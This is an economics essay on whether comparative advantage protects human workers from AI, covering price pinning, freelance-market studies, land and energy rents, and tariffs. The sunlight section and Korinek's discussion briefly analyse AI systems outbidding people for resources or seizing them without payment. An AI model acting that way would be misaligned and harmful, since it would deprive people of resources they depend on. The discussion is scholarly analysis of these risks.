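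Suppose 1,000 people can each either provide an hour of care or do other work that pays \$5 an hour. AI needs \$20 of compute to provide an hour of care. The table shows the price of an hour of care at different levels of combined income, including the carers' earnings.

| Everyone's combined income | AI can provide care, which takes 10% of spending | AI can provide care, but buyers never want more than 600 hours | Only people can provide care, which takes 10% of spending |
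|---|---|---|---|
| \$100,000 | \$10 | \$5 | \$10 |
| \$200,000 | \$20 | \$5 | \$20 |
| \$1 million | \$20 | \$5 | \$100 |
| \$10 million | \$20 | \$5 | \$1,000 |

If buyers spend a tenth of their income on care and accept it from an AI, the price rises with income until it reaches \$20 an hour. It stops there because buyers would switch to AI if a carer charged more. At a combined income of \$1 million, buyers want 5,000 hours at that price, of which the carers supply 1,000 and AI supplies the rest. This price pinning begins at the size the cloth example predicts. The carers' work is worth \$20,000 at \$20 an hour, and care is 10 per cent of spending, so the rest of the economy must be more than nine times as large as the carers' for pinning to occur.

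Cheaper AI makes this condition easier to meet, but it also lowers the price carers get. If an hour of AI care cost \$10, AI's costs would set the price once combined income reached \$100,000. If it cost \$4, the carers would take the \$5 jobs and leave all the care to AI.

People want only so much of some things, however rich they become. If buyers never want more than 600 hours of care, 400 of the carers have no customers. They undercut the others until the price falls to \$5, where they could earn as much in other work. AI's cost does not affect the price, because nobody pays \$20 for care that carers offer at \$5. No partner, however large, would change this, because at \$20 an hour buyers would never spend more than \$12,000 on care, while the carers could supply \$20,000 worth. As the rest of the economy grows, care's share of spending shrinks at the same rate.

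People who do supplementary work in Restrepo's model are in this position, which is why they earn less than the compute-equivalent wage. Restrepo's examples include design, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics. Restrepo suggests compute might go to projects such as fusion energy or asteroid defence instead, leaving much of today's labour market unchanged. But limited demand protects these jobs only while AI costs more than the people who do them. Customer support may not be essential to growth, but companies will automate it if AI can answer calls for less than their staff could earn elsewhere.

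### When buyers want a person

Some buyers want a service only if a person provides it. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s, yet people still follow human tournaments. AI can't compete for such buyers at any price, so its costs don't limit what human providers can earn. In the table, the price of human-only care reaches \$1,000 an hour when combined income is \$10 million.

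The larger partner can never meet the size condition here, because it can't produce any of the service itself. People's terms of trade keep improving as the partner grows, but people never capture the whole gain, since the partner would usually have paid more for some of the service.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a whole economy in which AI can't replace some workers, such as doctors, teachers and managers. In the model, their pay rises in proportion to total output because, as in the table, a fixed number of these workers receives a fixed share of the value of output.

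Pay would grow more slowly if that share fell. If people with a combined income of \$10 million spent only 0.1 per cent of it on human care, carers would earn \$10 an hour, no more than when combined income was \$100,000. Hourly pay would also halve if people who had lost other jobs doubled the number of carers.

Demand for human work also depends on who receives the income. If the owners of compute like to hire human musicians and carers, their spending gives people without compute a share of what AI produces. If AI systems kept their own earnings and had no use for human company, people could sell such services only to one another. Suppose AI systems received all but \$100,000 of the \$10 million, and people spent a tenth of their own income on care. The price of care would then be \$10 an hour instead of \$1,000, and further growth of the AI sector would not raise it.

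Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, in which case few services would be human-only in this strict sense. If \$200 of compute an hour were enough to win over buyers who prefer a human, the hourly price of human work would rise with income to \$200 and then stop. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is weaker for chess or a visit from a friend, where people value the person involved and more compute doesn't bring AI any closer to being a person.

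### A new partner or a new rival

In Mill's example, England and Germany do not trade at first, so opening trade gives English cloth-makers new customers. Most workers today already have customers. A translator, for example, sells to publishers and businesses, and when AI learns to translate, it competes with the translator for their work.

When AI does part of the work, the price settles at AI's cost in both situations. Sellers gain if their old price was below that cost, as the nurses' was in the bookkeeping example, and lose if it was above.

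Suppose ten translators each translate 100 pages a week at \$30 a page. Then AI can translate a page equally well for \$10 of compute. The price falls to \$10, and buyers want 3,000 pages a week instead of 1,000. The translators still do 1,000 and AI does the other 2,000.

| | Weekly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Buyers, on the 1,000 pages they already bought | +\$20,000 |
| Buyers, on 2,000 more pages | +\$20,000 |
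| Translators | −\$20,000 |
| Owners of compute, who sell at cost | 0 |
| Total | +\$20,000 |

The additional pages are worth between \$10 and \$30 each to buyers. If demand rises steadily as the price falls, the average is \$20, so buyers gain \$10 on each of them. Humanity is \$20,000 a week better off, and the AI sector gains none of this, as price pinning implies. But each translator's weekly pay has dropped from \$3,000 to \$1,000.

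The translators would lose less if they had other opportunities. If they could earn \$1,500 a week at something else, they would leave, and AI would translate all 3,000 pages. Each would lose \$1,500 instead of \$2,000, and the total gain would rise to \$25,000. In either case, the buyers could compensate the translators in full and still gain.

Jackson and Kanik work out the losses and the compensation for a whole economy. In their model, engineers work with some of the workers AI can replace, such as coders and data analysts, to build it. Businesses that need routine work done can buy AI or hire a replaceable worker. As long as businesses do both, the worker earns exactly what AI would cost for the same work. Each improvement in AI therefore lowers that wage, even though total output rises.

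The ratio of an engineer's pay to a replaceable worker's depends only on the AI industry's productivity, not on how many people are in each group. If each group accounts for half the cost of building AI, doubling the industry's productivity quadruples the ratio.

Because output grows, a tax on the engineers can leave every group better off than before AI. The tax rate needed to keep replaceable workers at their old level of consumption rises at first, as their wages fall, and later declines, as engineers' incomes grow. Giving replaceable workers an equal share of the growth requires a rate that never stops rising. The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so compensation would probably cost more in practice.

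### Fourteen people and unlimited copies

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, calculate what happens when a rival of this kind enters a small invented economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's productivity depends on the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, which is low if either skill is low. A coder working alone scores 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. Coordinators score only 1 at both tasks, but they help larger teams work together.

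Before AI, the fourteen people form two firms of seven and make 182 units of output, which sell for 0.30 each. Prices and wages are measured in the cost of running one copy of an AI. Coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators earn 2.41, although all of them would accept anything above 0.25. They earn so much more than that because buyers want more than fourteen people can make, and nobody can copy a good coder.

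An AI then arrives that is about as capable as the average person working alone, and firms can run as many copies as they like. Competition among firms lowers the price of output by about a third, to the cost of making a unit with AI. Coders' and writers' wages fall to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30, but all fourteen people keep working.

These wages are close to the compute-equivalent wage. Under the paper's production formula, a copy in a firm of the best size makes about 5 units, so it would take about 37 copies, at a cost of 1 each, to match the people's 182 units. The people's combined pay falls from 54.6 to about 37.

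Coders and writers lose less if they buy what they make. Their wages bought about 14 units of output before AI and still do, because the price of output has fallen about as much as their pay. They can afford less of anything that hasn't become cheaper, such as housing.

When AI becomes better than every person at both tasks, coders and writers still work, but for 0.39. They keep their jobs partly because they could get only 0.25 outside these firms. Imas and colleagues also run a version in which people can get 1 elsewhere and AI copies gradually become better at working together. All twelve coders and writers have jobs until all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and then all twelve lose them at once.

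Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios, not forecasts. The fall in price follows from the assumption that anyone can run another copy for 1, however many are already running. If compute were scarce, heavy use of AI would raise the rent on compute, and the price of output would fall less.

### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms are a good place to look for these effects, because the jobs are short and digital, and clients can easily try AI instead. Demand for work that AI does well began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, they found that posts for easily automated work fell 21 per cent relative to posts for manual work.

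More recent data show the decline continuing. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They measured each type of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could cut the time for by at least half. Translation scored highest, and audio production scored zero. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in the most exposed work fell 7.0 per cent relative to unexposed work. Over the last four quarters, the difference was 9.6 per cent. The sample leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, so the full decline may be larger.

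*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. It reports that between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts in general. Posts for video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for less often, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace.

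In 43 of the 63 types of work studied, either ChatGPT use was heavy and the share of Upwork posts fell, or use was light and the share rose. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, so AI can't be the only thing that changed. Customer service and technical support, for example, accounted for 6.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample and only 1.2 per cent of Upwork posts, yet their share of posts rose slightly in the year to early 2026.

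In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied firms that buy freelance work, using payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance platforms' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that were paying freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. Some of this decline would have happened without AI, because Stevens included only firms that were using freelancers in early 2022, and some of them were bound to stop needing any.

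### Whether prices fell to AI's cost

Stevens's results also allow a rough comparison between the cost of AI and the cost of freelancers. The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent \$0.03 more on AI for each \$1 less they spent on freelancers. In the next most reliant group, the figure was \$0.30. If AI was doing the same work, freelancers would have to charge 70 to 97 per cent less than before to match its price.

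The true gap is probably smaller, because these figures leave out the work employees do to instruct the AI and check its output, as well as any engineers firms hire to set it up. Stevens also left out Google's and Microsoft's AI products because payments for them were hard to identify. The firms that relied most on freelancers were spending unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so part of the later drop may have been a return to normal.

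Freelancers' hourly rates did not fall on that scale. Siddiq and Zhang found that the rates clients paid were fairly stable over the period, and each freelancer's rate typically varied by about \$8. In the earlier study by Demirci and colleagues, posts for writing fell by 30 per cent while pay rates rose slightly, according to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*.

Other measures do show some loss of income. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2 per cent fewer contracts and 5 per cent lower earnings after the new AI tools appeared, which implies they earned about 3 per cent less per contract. *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2024) found that translators on freelance platforms lost both work and earnings. In the 2024 European Language Industry Survey, most freelance translators reported lower prices,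 which had not happened in any earlier survey.

Average rates can stay steady while AI undercuts freelancers, because freelancers can leave. The translators in the example stop translating when they can earn more elsewhere, so the number of human translations falls and none sells for \$10. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research in which freelancers responded to AI by bidding on fewer jobs and applying for different kinds of work, and some left the platform.

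The mix of jobs changes too. Zhu suspects that AI mainly took short, simple jobs, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes another study in which demand for short-term work fell most. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of jobs at \$10 and \$50, for an average of \$30. If AI takes all the \$10 jobs and pushes the rest down to \$45, the average price rises by half even though each remaining job pays less.

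Hourly rates are also a poor measure of the price of finished work. A translator who uses AI to do twice as many pages in an hour can charge the same hourly rate while the client pays half as much per page. Such a fall in price would be easiest to see in fixed-price contracts, which make up 61 per cent of Siddiq and Zhang's sample, but their evidence on rates comes only from hourly contracts.

Chin and colleagues find that fixed-price budgets are 52 per cent higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41 per cent more hours on AI-related projects. Clients therefore seem to be ordering bigger projects without paying much more per hour. These figures don't show how the price of either kind of project has changed since AI arrived.

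Price competition among freelancers appears to have intensified. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates got more contracts than cheaper ones. Siddiq and Zhang found that over the last four quarters this lead shrank by 7.9 per cent more in the work most exposed to AI than in unexposed work. The advantage of good qualifications and reviews shrank by 10.3 per cent more. They conclude that AI is turning freelance labour into a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price because they expect similar results from everyone.

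Part of the explanation could be that AI lets anyone write an impressive profile, which makes profiles less informative. But education and work history, which are harder to embellish, also lost influence with clients. The shift towards cheaper freelancers is not firmly established. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly reassigned the exposure scores among types of work, about one in eight reassignments produced a change at least as large. Only 1 in 200 reproduced both changes together.

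Studies disagree about which freelancers lost most. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that monthly income fell by a further 1.7 per cent for every 1 per cent more a freelancer had earned in the past, which is consistent with a shrinking premium for skill. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that volume and earnings fell most in high-volume or lower-quality work, which fits AI taking the simplest jobs first.

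None of these studies follows the price of a fixed piece of work, such as a 1,000-word contract translated to a given standard, from before ChatGPT to the present. Price pinning would produce the observed combination of fewer jobs and steady hourly rates if AI already cost less than freelancers will accept. A weaker economy, or clients who no longer need the work, could also produce it.

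## When AI and humans need the same land and energy

Freelancers who lose their clients to AI need another way to make a living. In Mill's example, England always has one because it can stop trading and make its own linen again. That option is safe only because German buyers don't bid for the land and labour England would need to make linen.

Data centres need land, electricity and materials, and their owners buy these in the same markets as farmers and households. The AI sector can also grow quickly enough to use whatever they buy. In a discussion of *What about the horses* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and costs about \$300,000, while producing a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

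### A farm on rented land

Suppose a household rents one hectare and grows 10 tonnes of grain a year. Before AI, the landlord takes half the crop and the household keeps 5 tonnes.

AI then learns to do every kind of work. It needs \$1,000 of compute to do the household's year of farm work and \$2,000 to do a year of care work. Price pinning applies, so the household can earn \$2,000 a year by providing care. AI systems also grow grain, on land with the same rent, so 10 tonnes of grain sell for the rent of a hectare plus \$1,000. We assume throughout that property is secure, so nobody gets land or energy without the owner's consent.

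| Rent of a hectare | Price of a tonne of grain | Renter who farms (tonnes) | Renter who provides care (tonnes) | Owner who lets the hectare and provides care (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$200 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| \$4,000 | \$500 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| \$9,000 | \$1,000 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| \$19,000 | \$2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

At a rent of \$1,000, AI makes the household better off. The household can still refuse to trade and keep 5 tonnes, or it can provide care and buy 10.

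Data centres and solar farms then start competing for the land. Landlords let to whoever pays most, so anyone who wants to farm has to match the new offers. At a rent of \$9,000, a household that refuses to trade and farms for itself pays 9 of its 10 tonnes in rent and keeps 1. Care work buys it 2 tonnes, so the gain factor is still 2, as in every row. But the household now has less than half the grain it had before AI.

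Trade still can't hurt a partner who is free to refuse it, in the sense that trading leaves them no worse off than refusing would at today's rents. But as rents rise, what the household gets by refusing falls from 5 tonnes to 1, and the guaranteed minimum falls with it. This happens even though every exchange is voluntary, with the landlord accepting a better offer and the household picking the better of its two jobs. If the household needs 1.5 tonnes a year to survive, it can live on care work at a rent of \$9,000 but not at \$19,000.

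A household that owns its hectare is safe from this. It can farm the land and eat all 10 tonnes, whatever the rent. It does better by renting the land to a data centre and providing care, which brings in \$3,000 a year in the first row and \$21,000 in the last. Grain is so expensive by the last row that the \$21,000 buys only slightly more of it than the household could grow, but it buys seven times as much as the \$3,000 did of anything that takes only compute to make.

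Restrepo concedes that a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AI economy for scarce inputs, but argues in a footnote that this can't make people worse off as a group. Wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would rise in total even without counting income from compute, and people own both their labour and those resources. The total also rises in the table, where one tenant and one landlord shared 10 tonnes before AI and their combined income buys between 10.5 and 15 tonnes afterwards.

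That does little to help the tenant, who gets none of the rent. The reply also holds only if people keep owning the land. A family that sold its hectare when the rent was \$1,000 would have received a price based on that rent, or on the future rent buyers expected at the time. If rents later rose more than anyone had expected, the family would have to pay the higher rent as tenants.

### Whether rents have to rise

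Restrepo's other reply is that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Higher crop yields have the same effect as more land. Suppose AI finds a way to grow 50 tonnes on a hectare instead of 10, with no extra compute. At a rent of \$9,000, a tonne of grain would cost \$200 again, and a year of care work would buy 10 tonnes.

The tenant would be as well off as in the first row, but only by trading. A household that stuck to its old methods would grow 10 tonnes worth \$2,000 in total and couldn't pay the rent. So AI could make people richer but leave them unable to live without it. They would then depend on the terms of trade staying good.

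Rents also depend on how people spend the money that AI saves them. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. When automation gets cheaper, rents rise only if people end up using less of that resource to make automated goods, because they then have more left to bid for land.

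For example, suppose people have 100 units of the resource and always spend as much on land as they consume directly. If 40 units go into automated goods, people consume the other 60 directly and pay 60 in rent. Now suppose the cost of automated goods halves. If people buy 50% more of them, these goods use 30 units and rent rises to 70. If people buy three times as many, the goods use 60 units and rent falls to 40.

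This is a good reason to doubt that cheap AI goods must make land expensive. But it doesn't apply to the farm example, because automated production in Song's model uses no land. A data centre that outbids a farmer raises the rent directly, whatever consumers do with their savings.

Song also calculates that each person's share of land use is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of all other purchasing power. If the two count equally, someone with no land and 1 per cent of the other purchasing power gets to use 0.5 per cent of the land. If they also own 1 per cent of the land, they get to use 1 per cent.

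### Wages below subsistence

The farm example assumes a rising rent and follows its effects. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, starts instead from an equation for the output of a whole economy:

output = *A* × *L^a* × *K^b* × *W^c*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land, which stands for any essential resource that investment can't increase. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. AI that can do all human work counts as extra labour. As in Restrepo's model, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this equation is

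wage = *a* × output ÷ *L*.

The table shows the factor by which each quantity changes if the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| What changes | Output | Wage | Rent per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour grows 1,000-fold | 63 | 0.06 | 63 |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | 501 | 0.50 | 501 |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, and technology doubles | 1,002 | 1.00 | 1,002 |
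| Labour, capital and land grow 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row corresponds to Barnett's short-term worry that AI workers will multiply much faster than the capital they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require long planning and slow permits. When there is too little capital for all the workers, an extra worker adds very little output, and wages fall by 94 per cent.

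In the second row, capital has caught up but land has not, so wages still halve. Barnett compares this to the world before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farmers could raise the yield of their land, and wages sank to subsistence. The last row is close to Restrepo's basic model, in which no essential input is in fixed supply and wages don't fall however much compute there is.

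Technology can make up for scarce land, as the third row shows, and it has done so for the past two centuries. AI could speed up research and construction. Barnett therefore thinks wages could plausibly keep rising for many years after AGI is in wide use.

But Barnett doesn't expect this to last, because physical limits must eventually slow innovation. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, further growth in AI and capital pushes wages down, because land and energy don't grow with them.

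Wages can then fall below what people need to survive. In an economy without AI, wages that low would eventually rise again, because people would starve and labour would become scarce. But if AI can do the same work, employers don't need to pay enough to keep a person alive. The lowest possible wage becomes the cost of the energy an AI needs to do the job. Barnett expects this to be less than a person needs to live on, because AI doesn't get tired or distracted and so could do more work with the same energy. Food could also become more expensive if land is taken over to run more computers for AI.

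Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to let AI manage things. They are a personal judgement, since the equation shows whether each change raises or lowers wages but not when, and the slowdown in innovation could be centuries away.

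The odds also cover only wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. The equation partly supports this. In the second row, if people owned all the land, their combined income from work and land would be about 72 times what it was at the start, even though their wages had halved.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects to counting an AI as a fixed number of human workers. That would mean an AI that replaces 10 software engineers also replaces exactly 10 mechanics or 10 piano teachers. But AI's advantage over people varies from job to job, so people can specialise and will produce more when there is more AI. Tabarrok admits that this alone doesn't guarantee higher pay, since the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

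The farm example shows another way it can fail. AI's lead varies there too, and the tenant always doubles its grain by specialising in care, but a high enough rent outweighs that gain. Tabarrok's stronger evidence is that human wages rose for two centuries while the number of competing workers multiplied, because technology and capital grew even faster. Barnett accepts that this could continue for a while, so they disagree about how long innovation can outpace the growth in competing workers.

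### Owners of the fixed resource

If people can't rely on wages, much depends on who collects the rent. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats humans and machines as two populations that both supply labour, need a certain amount of output to maintain themselves, and depend on a fixed resource such as land or energy.

If people own everything, machines get only enough to keep them running, while people receive their wages and all the rent. If the machines are productive enough, more people can then live than could without them. Machines have to produce more than their own upkeep, because they also leave less land for each human worker. If land accounts for 20 per cent of output, a machine must produce at least 1.25 times as much as a person per unit of upkeep before it is worth having. If machines own the land, they collect the rent instead,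 and people have only their wages.

Korinek finds that as machines become ever more productive, human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the property, and machines have no property rights.
- AI has no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- AI can't do without something that only human labour can produce.

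The second is hard to believe for land and energy, and the third can't be true if AI can do all human work, which leaves ownership.

Machines could become owners without taking anything by force. In another set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) notes that they could accumulate resources within the ordinary market by being more productive or more patient than people. The slides list possible responses, including regular subsistence payments, efforts to steer technological progress, and a "human reservation" that would give people restricted property rights. Such rights might, for instance, let a family live on its hectare or rent it out, but not sell it.

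### Limits on data centres

Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* depends on a shortage of compute, which people can live without. But AI also uses energy, and if its owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food.

Smith points out that markets have moved local resources away from local people before. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

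Smith expects most governments to step in before AI does anything similar, either by limiting the resources it can use or by taxing its owners. When republishing the essay, Smith called for limits on data centres, though perhaps less strict than the hard cap that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Either policy could rescue the tenant household when rent is \$9,000. A law could reserve enough land for farming to bring farmland rents back to \$1,000, and a year of care work would again buy 10 tonnes of grain. Landlords would lose \$8,000 a hectare, and the economy would lose whatever the data centres could have produced there. Alternatively, the government could let data centres use the land and pay the household \$8,000 a year out of taxes. If rents stayed the same, the household would have \$10,000, which would also buy 10 tonnes. The payments would waste less than the land law,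 but the household would depend on the government to keep making them.

Neither might be necessary for some time. Smith cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the long run, so something other than energy must be making chip production expensive. While that remains true, AI can't use all the available power, because there aren't enough chips. But an AI that could do all human work could also build chip factories, so this protection may be weakest in the future Smith describes.

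### Horses

People who doubt that comparative advantage will protect human workers often bring up horses. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms.

Earlier machines had increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways replaced long-distance coaches. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833. But trains needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The combustion engine was different because, after decades of improvement, it could do almost all the work horses did.

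The same essay shows why comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 ton-miles, twice what the horse could haul in the same time. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

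Horses lost work even as their food got cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Smith blames the rising value of city land for stables and of the time people spent looking after horses. In the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the essay's author also comes to suspect that costs other than feed were decisive. By analogy, cheap food might not be enough to save human workers if housing or land kept getting more expensive.

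Tabarrok gives several reasons why people might fare better than horses did. One is that engines were about 100 times better than horses at every task horses did, which would mean there was little to gain from specialising. Another is that new technology makes people more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People also own the machines and can spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Tabarrok describes the argument as plausible rather than a mathematical deduction. It could fail if, for example, fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence took many jobs without adding much to growth.

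Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would disappear only if no part of any purchase paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain. If 85 per cent of spending went on things made entirely by AI, and labour made up 30 per cent of the cost of the rest, workers would still receive 4.5 per cent of all spending.

This minimum level of demand does not guarantee workers enough to live on. If workers receive 60 per cent of spending today, the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold before 4.5 per cent of it matched their present pay. Even then, how well they lived would depend on what landlords charged.

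The number of horses fell for two reasons, which people often conflate when they compare workers to horses. Horses' work stopped covering the cost of their upkeep, which depends on prices and could also happen to people. Horses were also property, so their owners decided whether to keep them, breed them or send them to slaughter. People whose wages don't cover their rent may still own land or shares that provide income, and can vote for a government that supports them.

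### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky's essay argues that superintelligent AI would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the \$170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is \$77, and Arnault won't give a stranger \$77 just because it is a tiny share of his wealth. An AI collecting all the Sun's energy would likewise have no reason to let Earth's share of the light through unless it cared about someone there.

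Yudkowsky compares paying for sunlight with human work to trying to get \$77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault might like the biscuit, but he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Price pinning applies to human work in the same way. If the AI could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it values than people could make for it, people who had to buy that sunlight would be outbid, as the tenant was.

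A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that the AI's opportunity cost matters, not whether it is more productive than people. That is right when people offer their labour, because the AI has more valuable uses for its time. But the opportunity cost of leaving Earth its sunlight is whatever the AI would have made with that sunlight, so here the objection supports Yudkowsky's conclusion.

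The outcome would be very different if people owned the sunlight and could charge the AI for it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. At the AI's autarky price, the person can sell a video for 4 hamburgers, which is better than using the same energy to make one. But the AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with the 10,000 joules that went into the video. If several AIs were competing for energy, its owner could sell those joules for nearly 2,000 hamburgers and stop making videos. Someone who had to buy the energy at that price could never afford to make a video.

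The essay is about a third possibility, in which the AI takes the energy without paying. It could then make 500 videos instead of buying one, so trade protects people only if something else already stops the AI from robbing them. Yudkowsky's remarks about Native Americans and their land are also about seizure, and as Sherrinford replied, an AI that can take whatever it wants doesn't need to trade.

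A low price doesn't necessarily prevent seizure either. In a comment on another article, Tabarrok notes that Europeans in the Americas could buy large tracts of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, but often took land by conquest anyway. He suggests bargaining might be easier with AI, because people and AI would at least share a language.

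## When the AI side sets its prices as a single actor

Even without seizing anything, an AI sector could take most of the gain from trade by controlling the price. In the cloth and linen example, England captured the whole gain because many German buyers bid against one another until cloth sold for what it cost to make in Germany. A single buyer acting for all of Germany would have had no reason to pay so much.

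Suppose the German government gives one company the sole right to buy English cloth. Germany can still make 20,000 yards of linen or 10,000 of cloth, and the company offers slightly more than 1.5 yards of linen for a yard of cloth. The English accept because that is slightly better than making their own linen. They sell the same 500 yards of cloth as before but receive about 750 yards of linen instead of 1,000. Germany keeps the other 250 yards, which is almost the entire gain from trade.

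### The optimum tariff

Germany can get the same result without a monopoly by putting a tariff of one-third on English cloth and letting its merchants compete. They still bid the price up to 2 yards of linen for a yard of cloth, but 0.5 yards go to the German government and only 1.5 yards reach England.

The optimum tariff is the one that benefits a country most. A higher tariff lowers the price foreigners receive, but they may respond by selling less. Let ε be the percentage by which they increase their sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. If Germany is paying a price *p*, one more yard of cloth costs it *p* for that yard, plus *p*/ε because it must now pay more for all the others. Germany does best to stop buying when this total, *p*(1 + 1/ε), equals the cost of making cloth at home. German merchants who face a tariff *t* stop when *p*(1 + *t*) equals that cost, so the optimum tariff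 is

*t* = 1/ε.

The optimum tariff is 10 per cent if ε is 10 and 50 per cent if ε is 2. In the example, the English sell 500 yards at any price between 1.5 and 2, so Germany can keep raising the tariff without losing any cloth. It must stop at one-third only because the English would go back to making linen if the price fell below 1.5.

McLaren (1994), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, shows that a much larger country can take the whole gain this way if the two countries' costs are similar or the goods are poor substitutes. Otherwise the small side keeps some of it. Take the AI sector that gives up 10 units of software for each unit of care. If people always spend half their income on each, an AI sector acting as one buyer would pay barely more than 1 unit of software for a unit of care, so people would gain almost nothing. If people switched between the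 two more readily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, such a low price would lead them to keep most of their care for themselves. The AI sector would do best to pay about 4.1 units, and the gain factor would be 4.1 instead of 10. (This assumes that people would split their spending equally at the AI sector's autarky price.)

The economist Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that a tax on exports has the same effect as a tax on imports. A German merchant who sets out with 2 yards of linen can hand over 0.5 yards as an export tax when leaving, or trade 1.5 yards for a yard of cloth in England and hand over the other 0.5 as an import tax on returning. Either way, the merchant gives up 2 yards of linen for a yard of cloth, and the English receive 1.5. An AI sector could therefore take the gain either by paying little for human work or by charging a lot for its own.

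*Lerner Symmetry* (Costinot and Werning, 2019) finds that import tariffs and export taxes can be equivalent even when trade is unbalanced, but only if foreigners own no assets in the country that imposes the tax. If people owned shares in AI companies, the two ways of taking the gain could therefore have different effects.

### Whether the small side can retaliate

England could impose a tariff of its own, but it is too small to change the price of linen in Germany, so the tariff would only distort what the English buy. *Do Big Countries Win Tariff Wars?* (Kennan and Riezman, 1988) models two countries that start with fixed quantities of two goods. If one is substantially bigger, it can expect to be better off in a tariff war than under free trade, even after the other retaliates.

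Opp (2010), in *Tariff wars in the Ricardian Model with a continuum of goods*, reaches the same conclusion using the ranked list of goods from Dornbusch and colleagues. The stronger comparative advantage is, the larger a country must be to prefer a tariff war. Melatos, Raimondos and Gibson (2019), in *Who Wins a Trade War?*, calculate from earlier simulations that a country about 1.8 times its partner's size was large enough.

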